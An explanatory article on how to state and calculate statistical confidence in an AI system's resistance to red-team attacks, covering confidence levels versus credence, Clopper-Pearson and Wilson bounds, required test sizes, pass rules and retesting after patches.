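# Stating confidence in an AI system's resistance to attacks

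## What does "90% confident that it resists at least 95% of attacks" mean?

Developers test an AI system's defences by trying many attacks and recording what happens, a practice called red teaming. The system is often a chatbot or an agent built on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text. The defences may be training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, or filters that check its inputs and outputs. An attack is an attempt to get past these defences. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a model, and regulators have begun to treat them as their main evidence. The result is usually a single number, such as "95% of attacks failed".

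A more careful statement gives two percentages: "We are 90% confident that the system resists at least 95% of attacks." Readers easily confuse them because they look alike. The 95% is the minimum share of attacks the system is claimed to resist, and the 90% is how strongly the evidence supports that claim.

### Five breaches in a hundred attacks

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant and keeps a pool of several thousand attacks, weighted so that common attacks count for more than rare ones. This weighted pool is the *attack population*. Testers draw 100 attacks from it at random, in proportion to the weights, and run each one once. A *judge*, which may be a person or a program, reads the assistant's responses and decides which attacks succeeded. Each success is a *breach*, and the judge finds 5. The *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that end in a breach, is therefore 5%, and the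 *resistance rate*, one minus the attack success rate, is 95%.

So far, this result only describes 100 attacks on one occasion, and it is indisputable if the judge made no mistakes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls such a statement descriptive and compares it with the survival rate in a drug trial. In the trial, 65% of the patients were alive after three years, which is a fact about those patients. A doctor who wants to know about patients outside the trial has to make an inference. The company does too, because it wants to know the *true* resistance rate, which is the rate it would find if it could run the whole attack population many times. Repeated runs matter because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The 95% that the company *observed* is an estimate of the true rate.

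More exactly, it is a point estimate, a single best guess with no indication of how far off it may be. It may be off by a fair amount. If the true resistance rate is 95%, a test of 100 attacks produces exactly 5 breaches about 18% of the time. The chance of that result is about 13% if the true rate is 93%, and about 10% if it is 97%. Seeing 5 breaches therefore isn't enough to tell which of these rates is the true one. A second draw of 100 attacks on the same assistant could easily produce 3 breaches or 8.

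The point estimate also doesn't show the size of the test. One breach in 20 attacks and 50 breaches in 1,000 both give 95%, but hardly anyone would trust the two results equally. The two-number claim includes a confidence level to account for this difference.

### What the 95% describes

Kaur argues that the measured rate of resistance depends on the model and four other things: the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about who attacks and with what means) and the sampling protocol. Changing any of these four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. For example, if the company removes the weakest attacks from its pool, its assistant will resist a smaller share of those that remain. The 95% is therefore a property of the system *over an attack population*, and a claim that doesn't name the population has no definite meaning.

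Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to write down what they are estimating before they estimate it: the criteria for a successful attack, a probability distribution over the attackers' goals, and the conditions under which the attackers work. They distinguish the success criteria, which define a breach, from the judge, which approximates those criteria in practice, often imperfectly.

Probability applies to attacks even though any given attack either works or doesn't. Software engineers had a similar argument decades ago, which *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes. Sceptics called a "probability of failure" meaningless because a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever exactly those circumstances recur. The reply, now widely accepted, was that the probability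 expresses our ignorance of which circumstances will cause failure and when they will arise. The same reasoning applies to attacks, although critics of probabilistic security measures object that attackers choose their inputs deliberately. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) treats this objection as the same old reluctance to use probability. Probability does still apply when attackers choose, but the critics are right that choice affects what the number covers. A resistance rate describes attacks that arrive in the proportions specified for the population, so an attacker who picks only the attacks that work faces a different rate.

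### What the 90% describes

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that it is confusing to attach a probability to a claim that already contains one. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.) They give the example of a weather forecaster who expects sun all day tomorrow. When she has forecast sun in the past, she has been wrong 1 time in 20. If that record is a guide to her future performance, she can say that it will probably be sunny and that she is 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes how reliable her forecasts of sun are.

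In the claim about the AI assistant, the outer number is 90%, and the "forecast" is that the true resistance rate is at least 95%. (In the other example, 95% is the outer number.) A forecaster who says "there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow" is a closer comparison, because her forecast itself contains a percentage, and one can still ask how much to trust her percentages.

However, the comparison only briefly addresses the difference between a track record and a degree of belief, for which statisticians and philosophers have separate names. Barrett and colleagues follow the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby in treating confidence as a degree of belief in a claim, but the forecaster's 95% comes from counting her past hits and misses. The same figure can serve for both, but the comparison connects them only through the proviso that her record is a guide to the future.

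A *confidence level* is how often a method of calculation would give a correct bound if testers repeated the whole test many times. This frequency is usually calculated rather than observed. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* gives the definition that goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman: a 90% procedure produces intervals that have a 90% probability, in repeated sampling, of containing the true value, whatever that value is. For a resistance rate, the interval of interest runs from a lower bound up to 100%. Because the method must be this reliable for strong and weak systems alike, the tester doesn't need a prior opinion about which kind she has.

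A *credence* is a person's degree of belief. *Bayesian Epistemology* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who is 80% confident that a possibility holds as having a credence of 0.8 in it. Here the credence would be someone's probability that *this* assistant has a true resistance rate of at least 95%, given the test and everything else they believe. Two engineers who apply the same method to the same 5 breaches will get the same bound at the same confidence level. If one has watched ten earlier versions of the assistant do well and the other has seen the company's last product fail within a week, their credences will differ, though neither is necessarily making an error.

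A deliberately useless method shows how much a method's confidence level can differ from the credence a particular result deserves. A tester ignores the test data and rolls a ten-sided die. If she rolls a 1, she announces that the system resists 100% of attacks. On any other roll, she announces that it resists at least 0%, which is always true. For any imperfect system, this method is right nine times in ten, so its confidence level is 90%. If she rolls a 1 after watching 5 breaches, the method's confidence level is still 90%, but her credence in the announcement should be zero because the breaches have disproved it. Real methods use the data and don't produce this kind of absurdity in a test like the company's, but their 90% also describes how often the method is right over many uses.

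It is very common to confuse the two. The guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists among its misinterpretations the belief that a particular 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. Once calculated, the interval either contains the value or doesn't. Giving a probability for the particular case also requires a prior distribution, which describes how probable the various true rates were before the test. Even researchers who write about statistics make this mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, cites a 1999 study that presented as correct the statement that the interval shows where the true mean "is likely to reside".

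"We are 90% confident that it resists at least 95% of attacks" is ambiguous. In everyday English it expresses a credence, but in a test report it more often gives a confidence level. A company reporting a confidence level could write: "We used a method whose lower bounds are correct in at least 90% of tests, and it gave a lower bound of 95%." A company reporting a credence could write: "Given this test and what we believed before it, we think there is a 90% probability that the true rate is at least 95%." It should also state what it believed before the test.

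The *Analytic Standards* (2015) of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence forbid intelligence analysts to put a confidence level and the likelihood of an event in the same sentence, "to avoid confusion". A research paper from the National Intelligence University reports that questions from senior readers revealed this confusion. In that setting, "confidence" is a grade expressed in words and based largely on the quality of the sources, so the rule doesn't transfer directly. But it does suggest splitting the claim into two sentences when the reader is not a statistician.

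### Trading one number against the other

The same test supports many two-number claims. *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) gives an example from software that must respond correctly whenever it is called on, such as the system that shuts down a reactor. Each call is a "demand". Suppose the software handles 4,602 demands in testing without a failure. The paper states three claims that this evidence supports about the true probability of failure on a demand. The last column gives the equivalent resistance rate for each.

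| Confidence | Probability of failure is below | Share of demands handled correctly is above |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 90% | 0.0005 | 99.95% |
| 50% | 0.00015 | 99.985% |

The rows all describe the same software. The same evidence supports a stronger claim with less confidence, and there are infinitely many other claims between these rows. The same is true of the company's 100 attacks. With 5 breaches, the company can say with high confidence that the assistant resists at least 85% of the attack population, and with very little confidence that it resists at least 97%. It can't say with 90% confidence that the assistant resists at least 95%, because 95% is exactly the observed rate, and a true rate of 93% could easily have produced the same 5 breaches by chance.

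A resistance rate stated without a confidence level means almost nothing, because any claim has some level of confidence, however low. Littlewood asks whether his audience would board an aircraft if the regulator were 0.1% confident that the flight control software met its target.

In practice, people make this trade without putting a number on their confidence. When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s, the original requirement was that its software-based protection system should fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. According to Bishop and colleagues, the experts could not agree that the evidence gave them enough confidence in this claim. The regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 for the software after a review of the wider plant found, among other things, that a stronger claim could be made for a simpler hardware backup. They had weakened the software claim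 until they were confident enough in it, but nobody had said how confident that was. Littlewood thought the regulators were honest and extremely competent, but he still asked, if a regulator is 90% confident, "what about the other 10%?"

A claim, made with 90% confidence, that the AI assistant resists at least 95% of attacks doesn't show how far below 95% the true rate is if the claim is false. It might be 94%, which few people would mind, or 60%. A tester can narrow this down without running more tests by publishing several bounds from the same data, such as a lower bound held with 99% confidence alongside the 95% bound held with 90% confidence.

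A developer can sometimes be more confident by arguing for a weaker claim. Barrett and colleagues describe a developer who could claim that a system poses no cyber risk, but would be more confident claiming only that the probability of harm above a certain size is below a certain limit. The weaker claim is usually more useful to decision-makers because it allows for a small risk that everyone knows exists.

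The simple calculations behind these confidence figures assume that the system doesn't change during testing and is the same one the company will release. They also assume that the attacks are drawn independently from a defined population, and that the judge never misses a breach or reports a false one. Bishop and colleagues state two of these assumptions for their own software example, a perfect judge of failures and test cases that arise with the same probabilities as in real use, and add that any doubt about them should lower the assessor's confidence. That reduction is generally harder to calculate than the effect of a small sample, and it is likely to require expert judgment.

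## How is the confidence calculated from test results?

A two-number claim is easiest to calculate when every attack in the test fails. Suppose the company in the earlier example draws 100 attacks independently from its attack population, and the judge finds no breaches. The observed resistance rate is 100%. But a system with a small weakness can easily resist 100 attacks, so the company needs to calculate how large a weakness the test could plausibly have missed.

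### When every attack fails

Call the true attack success rate p. A single attack then fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, a test of 100 attacks finds no breaches about 37% of the time, so a clean result hardly counts against a rate of 1%. If p is 10%, a clean result happens about 3 times in 100,000, so the company can practically rule that rate out. Somewhere between the two there has to be a cut-off, and the confidence level determines where it lies. For 95% confidence, the tester finds the rate at which a clean result has a probability of exactly 5%:

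(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 attacks, p comes to 2.95%. The lower bound on the resistance rate is therefore just over 97%.

This counts as 95% confidence because, whatever the system's true attack success rate, at most 5% of tests will be clean and lead to a false claim. If the true rate is higher than 2.95%, the claim made after a clean test is false, but the system passes such a test less than 5% of the time. If the true rate is 2.95% or lower, the claim is true.

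The same equation gives Littlewood's three claims about software that handled 4,602 demands without a failure. With n set to 4,602, replacing 0.05 with 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 gives his figures for 99%, 90% and 50% confidence.

You can estimate p without a calculator. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is roughly 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. For 100 clean attacks it gives 3%, against the exact 2.95%, and for 20 it gives 15%, against 13.9%. The error is larger in small tests, but it always makes the claim more cautious. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, reports that regulators require the rule for side effects that didn't appear in a trial, and that it was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975.

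The 3 in the rule applies to 95% confidence. It becomes 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the full formula because people running a small early trial may want a different confidence level.

### When some attacks succeed

The company's actual test had 5 breaches in 100 attacks. The reasoning is the same, except that the tester now calculates the probability of 5 or fewer breaches at each possible true rate.

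| True attack success rate | True resistance rate | Chance of 5 or fewer breaches in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 61.6% |
| 7% | 93% | 29.1% |
| 9% | 91% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 12% | 88% | 1.5% |

The chance of 5 or fewer breaches falls to 5% when the true attack success rate is about 10.2%. Any higher rate would make that result too improbable at the chosen confidence level, so the 95% lower bound on the resistance rate is about 89.8%.

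This is the *Clopper-Pearson* bound, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. For x breaches in n attacks, it is the value of p that solves

P(0 breaches) + P(1 breach) + … + P(x breaches) = 0.05

where the probability of exactly k breaches is the number of ways to choose k attacks out of n, times pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If x is zero, only the first term is left, and the equation reduces to the one for a clean test. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, notes that in general the equation has no simple solution and needs a computer. Most statistical packages include it. They use the fact that the answer is a percentile of a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For the company's test, it is the 95th percentile of the beta distribution with parameters 6 and 95, which are x + 1 and n − x.

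Statisticians also call the bound "exact", which is slightly misleading because its coverage is *at least* 95%, whatever the true rate, rather than exactly 95%. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) explains that the word refers to the equation's use of true binomial probabilities instead of approximations.

The claim "at least 95%" therefore fails by a wide margin, even though the company observed a resistance rate of 95%. Lowering the confidence level to 90% raises the bound only to 90.9%. Five breaches in 100 would support "at least 95%" only at confidence levels up to 38% (100% minus the 61.6% in the first row of the table). With a single breach, the bound at 95% confidence would have been 95.3%, enough to support the claim.

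### One-sided and two-sided bounds

All the bounds so far are *one-sided*. The company claims that its assistant resists at least a certain share of attacks. That claim is false only if the true rate is lower, so the whole 5% risk of error can be assigned to that possibility. Most software and most published error bars use *two-sided* intervals, which also give an upper limit and usually allow a 2.5% risk of error at each end. For 5 breaches in 100, the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the resistance rate runs from 88.7% to 98.4%. Its lower end is more than a percentage point below the one-sided bound because it is a 97.5% lower bound rather than a 95% one.

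Both versions are valid, but a reader can't compare two reports without knowing which one each used. The results also differ when no attack succeeds. After 100 attacks with no breaches, the one-sided bound is 97.0% and the lower end of the two-sided interval is 96.4%. A tester whose software offers only two-sided intervals can get a one-sided 95% bound by using the lower end of a 90% interval.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applied the Clopper-Pearson method to harmful outputs and objected that, when the sample contained none, the lower bound on the probability of harm was zero, which is trivially true. This is a limitation for anyone trying to prove that a model is at least somewhat dangerous. To support a resistance claim, a developer needs to show that the model is at least fairly safe. That requires the upper bound, which is informative even when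 the test finds no harmful outputs.

### Simpler methods and where they break down

The method in most introductory textbooks is the *normal approximation*, also called the Wald interval. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The tester calculates the standard error of the observed rate (a measure of how much the rate would vary from test to test) and subtracts a multiple of it from that rate. If s is the observed resistance rate, the standard error is the square root of s(1 − s)/n, which is 2.2 percentage points for the company's test. The one-sided 95% lower bound is 1.645 standard errors below the observed rate of 95%, or 91.4%.

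If no attack succeeds, s is 1, so s(1 − s) and the standard error are both zero. The bound is then 100%, whether the tester ran 3 attacks or 3,000. This happens because the formula uses the variation in the sample to estimate how much results vary, and a sample without breaches has no variation. With 1, 2 or 3 breaches in 100 attacks, the method's two-sided 95% interval extends above 100% resistance, which is impossible.

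The *bootstrap* has the same weakness. A computer draws 100 results at random from the 100 in the test, putting each one back before drawing the next, and calculates the resistance rate in this new sample. It repeats this thousands of times, and the tester takes the bound from the spread of rates. If the test had no breaches, none of the new samples can have any either, so every rate is 100%, and so is the bound.

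The *Wilson interval*, which E. B. Wilson published in 1927, also uses the bell curve but avoids the collapse. For each possible true rate, the tester asks whether the observed rate lies within 1.645 standard errors of it, and calculates the standard error from the *possible* rate instead of the observed one. A true attack success rate of 2% would produce some variation between tests even if this particular test had none. Solving for the highest rate that passes gives an upper bound on the attack success rate of

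[x + z²/2 + z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

where z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. The lower bound on the resistance rate is one minus this value. The four methods give the following one-sided 95% lower bounds on the resistance rate.

| Method | 5 breaches in 100 | No breaches in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 91.4% | 100% |
| Bootstrap | 91.0% | 100% |
| Wilson | 90.1% | 97.4% |
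| Clopper-Pearson | 89.8% | 97.0% |

With 5 breaches, the methods differ by less than two percentage points, and all of them reject the claim of "at least 95%". After a test with no breaches, the normal approximation and the bootstrap would lead the company to claim perfect resistance.

### How often each method is right

A 95% method should give a correct bound in 95% of tests, and one can check this for a given true rate. Suppose the true resistance rate is 95% and the tester runs 100 attacks. The normal approximation gives a bound that is too high when there are 2 breaches or fewer, which happens in 12% of tests, so it is correct in only 88%. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson bounds are too high only when there is at most 1 breach, so both are correct in 96% of tests. If the true resistance rate is 99%, the normal approximation is correct in only 63% of tests, because more than a third of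 tests have no breaches and the method then gives a bound of 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, used simulation to make a much broader comparison. ("CLT" is the central limit theorem, and "evals" are evaluations of language models.) They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of independent right-or-wrong results for tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, giving 80,000 simulated tests in total. They calculated two-sided intervals for each test at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate.

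In the small tests, the normal approximation and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate much less often than their stated confidence level, though both improved as the tests grew. They were also wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved. The Wilson interval stayed close to its stated level at every test size, as did a Bayesian interval, which starts from a prior belief about the rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval contained the true rate more often than its stated level.

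Bowyer and colleagues spread the true rates evenly from 0 to 1, so most of the simulated systems were far weaker than one a company would advertise as resisting 95% of attacks. The normal approximation does worse near 100% resistance than it does on average across all rates, as the 63% figure shows. They also ran simulations with the true rate fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%, using 3,000 simulated datasets for each, and report much the same behaviour. The even spread also favoured the Bayesian method, because its prior was the same distribution. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small tests.

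Older studies of the same formulas also found that the normal approximation's coverage is too low. With 20 observations and a stated level of 95%, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) found an average coverage of 85.1%, falling almost to zero at extreme true rates. *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) found that coverage was still far too low for almost all true rates with 100 observations.

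There is less agreement about whether to use Wilson or Clopper-Pearson. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or a Bayesian interval and consider Clopper-Pearson too conservative. It is conservative because breaches are whole numbers. With 100 attacks, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound is right in 99.1% of tests if the true resistance rate is 95.4%, but in only 95.2% if it is 95.3%, because a test with 1 breach then gives a bound just above the true rate. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) describes this saw-tooth pattern as common to every method for estimating a proportion. The Clopper-Pearson bound is always right at least as often as the stated confidence level, but Wilson's sometimes is not. If the true resistance rate is 97.3%, 6.5% of tests with 100 attacks have no breaches, and Wilson's bound for those tests is 97.4%, which is too high.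 Wilson's bound is therefore right in 93.5% of tests, while the Clopper-Pearson bound is right in all of them.

Clopper-Pearson seems the better choice for a public safety claim. A claim that is slightly too modest does little harm, and the tester doesn't know in advance whether the true rate is one at which Wilson falls short. The extra caution also changes the bounds only slightly. Thulin calculated that the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is wider than Wilson's by about 1/n on average, or one percentage point for 100 attacks, and in the company's test the one-sided bounds differ by only 0.3 points. He adds that some regulators insist on exact intervals. A 90% Clopper-Pearson interval also always lies inside the 95% one, which isn't true of some shorter exact intervals. A company that publishes several Clopper-Pearson bounds from the same data therefore can't contradict itself. Wilson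 is a reasonable default for comparing many systems, where errors in both directions matter equally.

### When the normal approximation is good enough

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating standard errors from the central limit theorem when an evaluation has a large number of questions. This advice is better than the simulations may suggest. Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, was writing for researchers who often reported benchmark scores without any error bars. His three invented examples have between 164 and 5,000 questions and scores between 63% and 88%. Anthropic's summary of the paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), likewise refers to evaluations with "hundreds or thousands of unrelated questions".

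Under those conditions the choice of method hardly matters. If the company found 50 breaches in 1,000 attacks, the normal approximation would give a lower bound of 93.9%, and both Wilson and Clopper-Pearson would give 93.7%. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse in large tests, so there is little reason to risk using the approximation. Miller's method also handles scores that aren't pass or fail, such as a judge's rating of harm on a scale from 0 to 1. In *evalci*, a software library that calculates Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, Chandrahas (2026) warns that these two methods assume independent pass-or-fail scores.

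However, a large number of attacks isn't enough if the defence is very strong. With 2 breaches in 1,000 attacks, the normal approximation puts the upper bound on the attack success rate at 0.43%, but the Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.63%, almost half as high again. Before using the approximation, a tester should look at the number of breaches as well as the number of attacks. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of attacks that get language models to ignore their safety training, used Wilson intervals for this reason even with 5,000 runs, because attack success rates are often close to 0 or 1. (The runs were 1,000 prompts repeated five times each, so they weren't fully independent, which is a separate problem that the Wilson formula doesn't correct.)

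### What a 95% bound doesn't tell the company

Suppose the company fixes its assistant, tests the new version with 100 fresh attacks and finds 1 breach. The 95% lower bound is now 95.3%. The method gives only a confidence level, not a credence, so one cannot conclude that there is a 95% probability that the new version resists at least 95% of attacks. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls this mistaken inference the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy". Neyman asked whether one could give such a probability for a sample already drawn, and wrote that the answer was "obviously in the negative".

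The two numbers can differ widely. Suppose a testing firm runs 100 attacks on each of 1,000 systems and certifies a system as resisting at least 95% of attacks if it has no more than 1 breach. Unknown to the firm, 990 of the systems have a true resistance rate of 94%, and the other 10 have a rate of 99%. Each weak system has a 1.5% chance of passing, so about 15 of them pass by luck. Each strong system has a 74% chance, so about 7 of them pass. The firm's lower bounds are correct in about 985 of the 1,000 tests, which is more than the method guarantees, but about 15 of the 22 certificates, or two thirds, are false.

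The calculation was correct. The confidence level applies to all the tests, including the many in which the firm found several breaches and correctly set a low bound. A buyer looks only at systems that passed, and the share of those with false certificates depends on how many of the 1,000 systems were weak. If all of them had been strong, every certificate would have been true.

Training doesn't reliably prevent this mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* describes a 2014 survey in which Rink Hoekstra and colleagues showed more than 500 Dutch students and researchers a 95% interval and six false statements about it. Only about 2% recognised that all six were false, and experience made no meaningful difference. One of the statements expressed 95% confidence that the true mean was inside the reported interval, much like the company's claim.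 Other researchers have criticised the survey's methodology, and a statistician could defend that statement as shorthand for a claim about the method used to calculate the interval. But a company can't count on readers to take it that way, so it should say which method it used and whether the bound is one-sided.

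## How many attacks must be tested?

A company planning a test can run the zero-breach calculation backwards. It first chooses the resistance rate R that it wants to claim and the confidence level C. A system whose true rate is exactly R resists n independent attacks in a row with probability Rⁿ, and a clean test supports the claim if this probability is no more than 1 − C. The shortest test that achieves this has

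n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

attacks, rounded up to a whole number. To claim 95% resistance with 95% confidence, the company divides ln 0.05, which is −2.996, by ln 0.95, which is −0.0513. The answer is 58.4, so it needs 59 attacks, and all of them have to fail.

| Claimed resistance rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
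| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra attacks than raising the level of resistance claimed. Moving from 90% to 99% confidence doubles the number of attacks needed, because ln 0.01 is twice ln 0.1, while moving from 99% to 99.9% resistance multiplies it by ten.

Nuclear engineers get the same numbers from Wilks' formula. They run a computer simulation of an accident 59 times with randomly varied inputs and take the highest result, such as a peak temperature. They can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of all possible results lie below that value. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), of Idaho National Laboratory, say this approach is common in their industry but warn that a test with so few runs can be overly conservative. A test of 59 attacks has the same drawback.

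### Allowing some breaches

A single breach fails the 59-attack test, so even a good system can easily fail. The company can instead adopt a more forgiving *pass rule*, testing n attacks and making the claim only if at most c are breaches. For each c, it needs the smallest n for which a system with a true rate of exactly 95% has at most a 5% chance of passing. *Estimation of a quantile by Wilks' method*, from the documentation for the statistics library OpenTURNS, tabulates sizes equivalent to 59, 93, 124 and 153 attacks for 0, 1, 2 and 3 allowed breaches.

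| Pass rule | Chance of passing at a true rate of 95% | at 97% | at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 attacks, no breaches | 4.85% | 17% | 55% |
| 93 attacks, at most 1 breach | 5.00% | 23% | 76% |
| 124 attacks, at most 2 breaches | 4.95% | 28% | 87% |
| 153 attacks, at most 3 breaches | 4.94% | 32% | 93% |

All four rules support the same claim with the same confidence, but they differ in how often they fail good systems. A system with a true resistance rate of 99% lets through a fifth as many attacks as the claim allows, yet it fails the 59-attack test 45% of the time. It fails the 153-attack test about 7% of the time. Failing a small test is therefore weak evidence that a system is bad.

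Hallee and Metzroth found a similar improvement when they applied Wilks' formula to a bell curve with a known 95th percentile. The limit was 41% too high with 59 runs, and 29% too high with 93 runs when they used the second-highest result.

A system that resists 97% of attacks is closer to the threshold, and even the 153-attack rule fails it about two times in three. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the company would need about 630 attacks, with up to 22 breaches allowed. Statisticians call this a power calculation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses one to set the number of test cases for AI systems, with separate allowances for passing a bad system and failing a good one. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs trained by trial and error, warns that the number of tests needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the permitted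 one.

The best rule therefore depends on how strong the developers think their system is. If they think it resists 99.9% of attacks, they can expect it to pass the 59-attack test 94% of the time, so they have little reason to plan a longer one.

### Trying again until the system passes

Suppose the true resistance rate is just under 95%. The system has about a 4.85% chance of passing the 59-attack test, which is the risk of error the company accepted. If the company runs the whole test ten times with fresh attacks, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − 0.0485)¹⁰, or about 39%. A customer who sees only the successful test can't tell that the company ran nine others.

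Pal and Makai (2004) pointed out a related weakness in the nuclear method in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*. An analyst who repeats the simulations may well find a higher limit than the first time. With 59 runs in each set, the chance is one half, because the two sets are equally likely to contain the highest result.

The company can allow for repeated tries by setting the maximum number in advance. If it wants up to ten, it can require 104 attacks without a breach for any one try to pass, which keeps the total risk of a false pass below 5%. It should also fix the attack population, the judge and the number of breaches allowed in advance, and report every try.

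*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a similar order for certifying AI systems. The first step is to set an acceptable failure rate, which is a decision about values rather than a technical one. Testers can then calculate the size of the test before running it. The system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the acceptable rate. In a small example from *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an automated evaluator produced no false signals on 20 control components. The 95% upper limit on its false-signal rate was 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance fixed beforehand, so the evaluator passed. Someone choosing the tolerance afterwards could always make the evaluator pass by setting it above the limit.

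Extending a test also gives a weak system another chance to pass. Suppose the company plans 59 attacks but will carry on to 93 if it sees one breach, so that it can use the one-breach rule. A system that resists just under 95% of attacks now passes 7.5% of the time. *CORE-RL* suggests adding test runs only while certification still looks feasible. Giving up early can't cause a false pass, but a tester who also stops as soon as the result looks good enough needs a different calculation.

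### Checking after every attack

One such calculation works like a bet. The tester starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets against the hypothesis that the true resistance rate is 95% or lower. Each time an attack fails, she multiplies her money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. Each time there is a breach, she multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the true rate is exactly 95%, she neither gains nor loses on average, because

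0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 1

If the true rate is lower, she loses on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that she *ever* reaches 20 units in such a game is at most 1 in 20. So she can check her money after every attack and make the claim with 95% confidence as soon as she has 20 units.

This freedom lengthens the shortest possible test, one with no breaches, from 59 attacks to 73, and each breach adds about 40 more. A system with a true rate of 99% is certain to pass eventually, after about 122 attacks on average. A system at 97% passes only about half the time, however long she continues, because she chose multipliers that suit a 99% system. The 59-attack rule is an extreme version of the same bet. A failed attack multiplies her money by 1/0.95 and a breach reduces it to zero, so 59 failed attacks in a row take her to 20.6 units.

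Statisticians call measures of this kind *e-values*. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses them for audits in which testers choose each new attack based on earlier results. The limit on false claims still holds in these audits, but auditors must define what the result describes, because the attacks no longer come from a fixed population in fixed proportions.

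### Patching and retesting

A company that finds a breach will usually patch the system and must then decide how long the next test should be. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The utility had offered to show, with 99% confidence, that the software would fail on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000, which requires 4,603 demands in a row without a failure. If the software failed during the test, engineers would have to fix the fault, and one proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test. This looked cautious because it gave the software no credit for the demands it had handled before the failure.

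Littlewood and Wright objected that restarting the count also discards the failure, which is evidence against the software and perhaps against the people who wrote it. Software whose faults were never fixed would eventually pass if the count could restart often enough. They proposed keeping the whole record and basing the total number of demands required on the number of failures. Starting from a prior belief that treats every failure probability as equally likely, they calculated totals of 4,602 demands with no failures, 6,635 with one and 8,402 with two. (The equivalent totals for a confidence level are larger by one.) If the software fails on demand 1,000, it must then handle another 5,635 without failure, about a thousand more than if the count had restarted.

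The AI company can apply the same idea to its totals of 59, 93, 124 and 153 attacks. If the first breach comes on the tenth attack, the patched system must resist another 83 attacks to reach the total of 93. Restarting the test would require only 59. The two approaches require the same number if the breach comes on attack 34, and restarting is stricter if it comes later. After a breach on attack 59, for example, the system must resist only 34 more attacks to reach 93, compared with 59 if the test restarts.

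Over several rounds, keeping the record is still more cautious than restarting the count after each breach. Suppose the true rate is just under 95% and the patches make no difference. The system then has an 18% chance of passing within four rounds if the company restarts the count, and a 10.6% chance if it keeps the record. Because 10.6% is about twice the 5% chance of error that a claim of 95% confidence allows, the cumulative totals don't justify that claim. They can still support a credence, because Littlewood and Wright's Bayesian calculation depends only on the number of demands and failures, not on when the tester decided to stop.

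Littlewood and Wright preferred another rule, which makes the next test longer after *every* failure. It replaces the bound on the failure rate with a prediction, for example a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will all succeed. They argued that users care more about future performance than about a bound. For software that runs continuously, the probability of no failure in the next t₀ hours, after j failures in t hours of testing, is

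(t / (t + t₀))^(j + 1)

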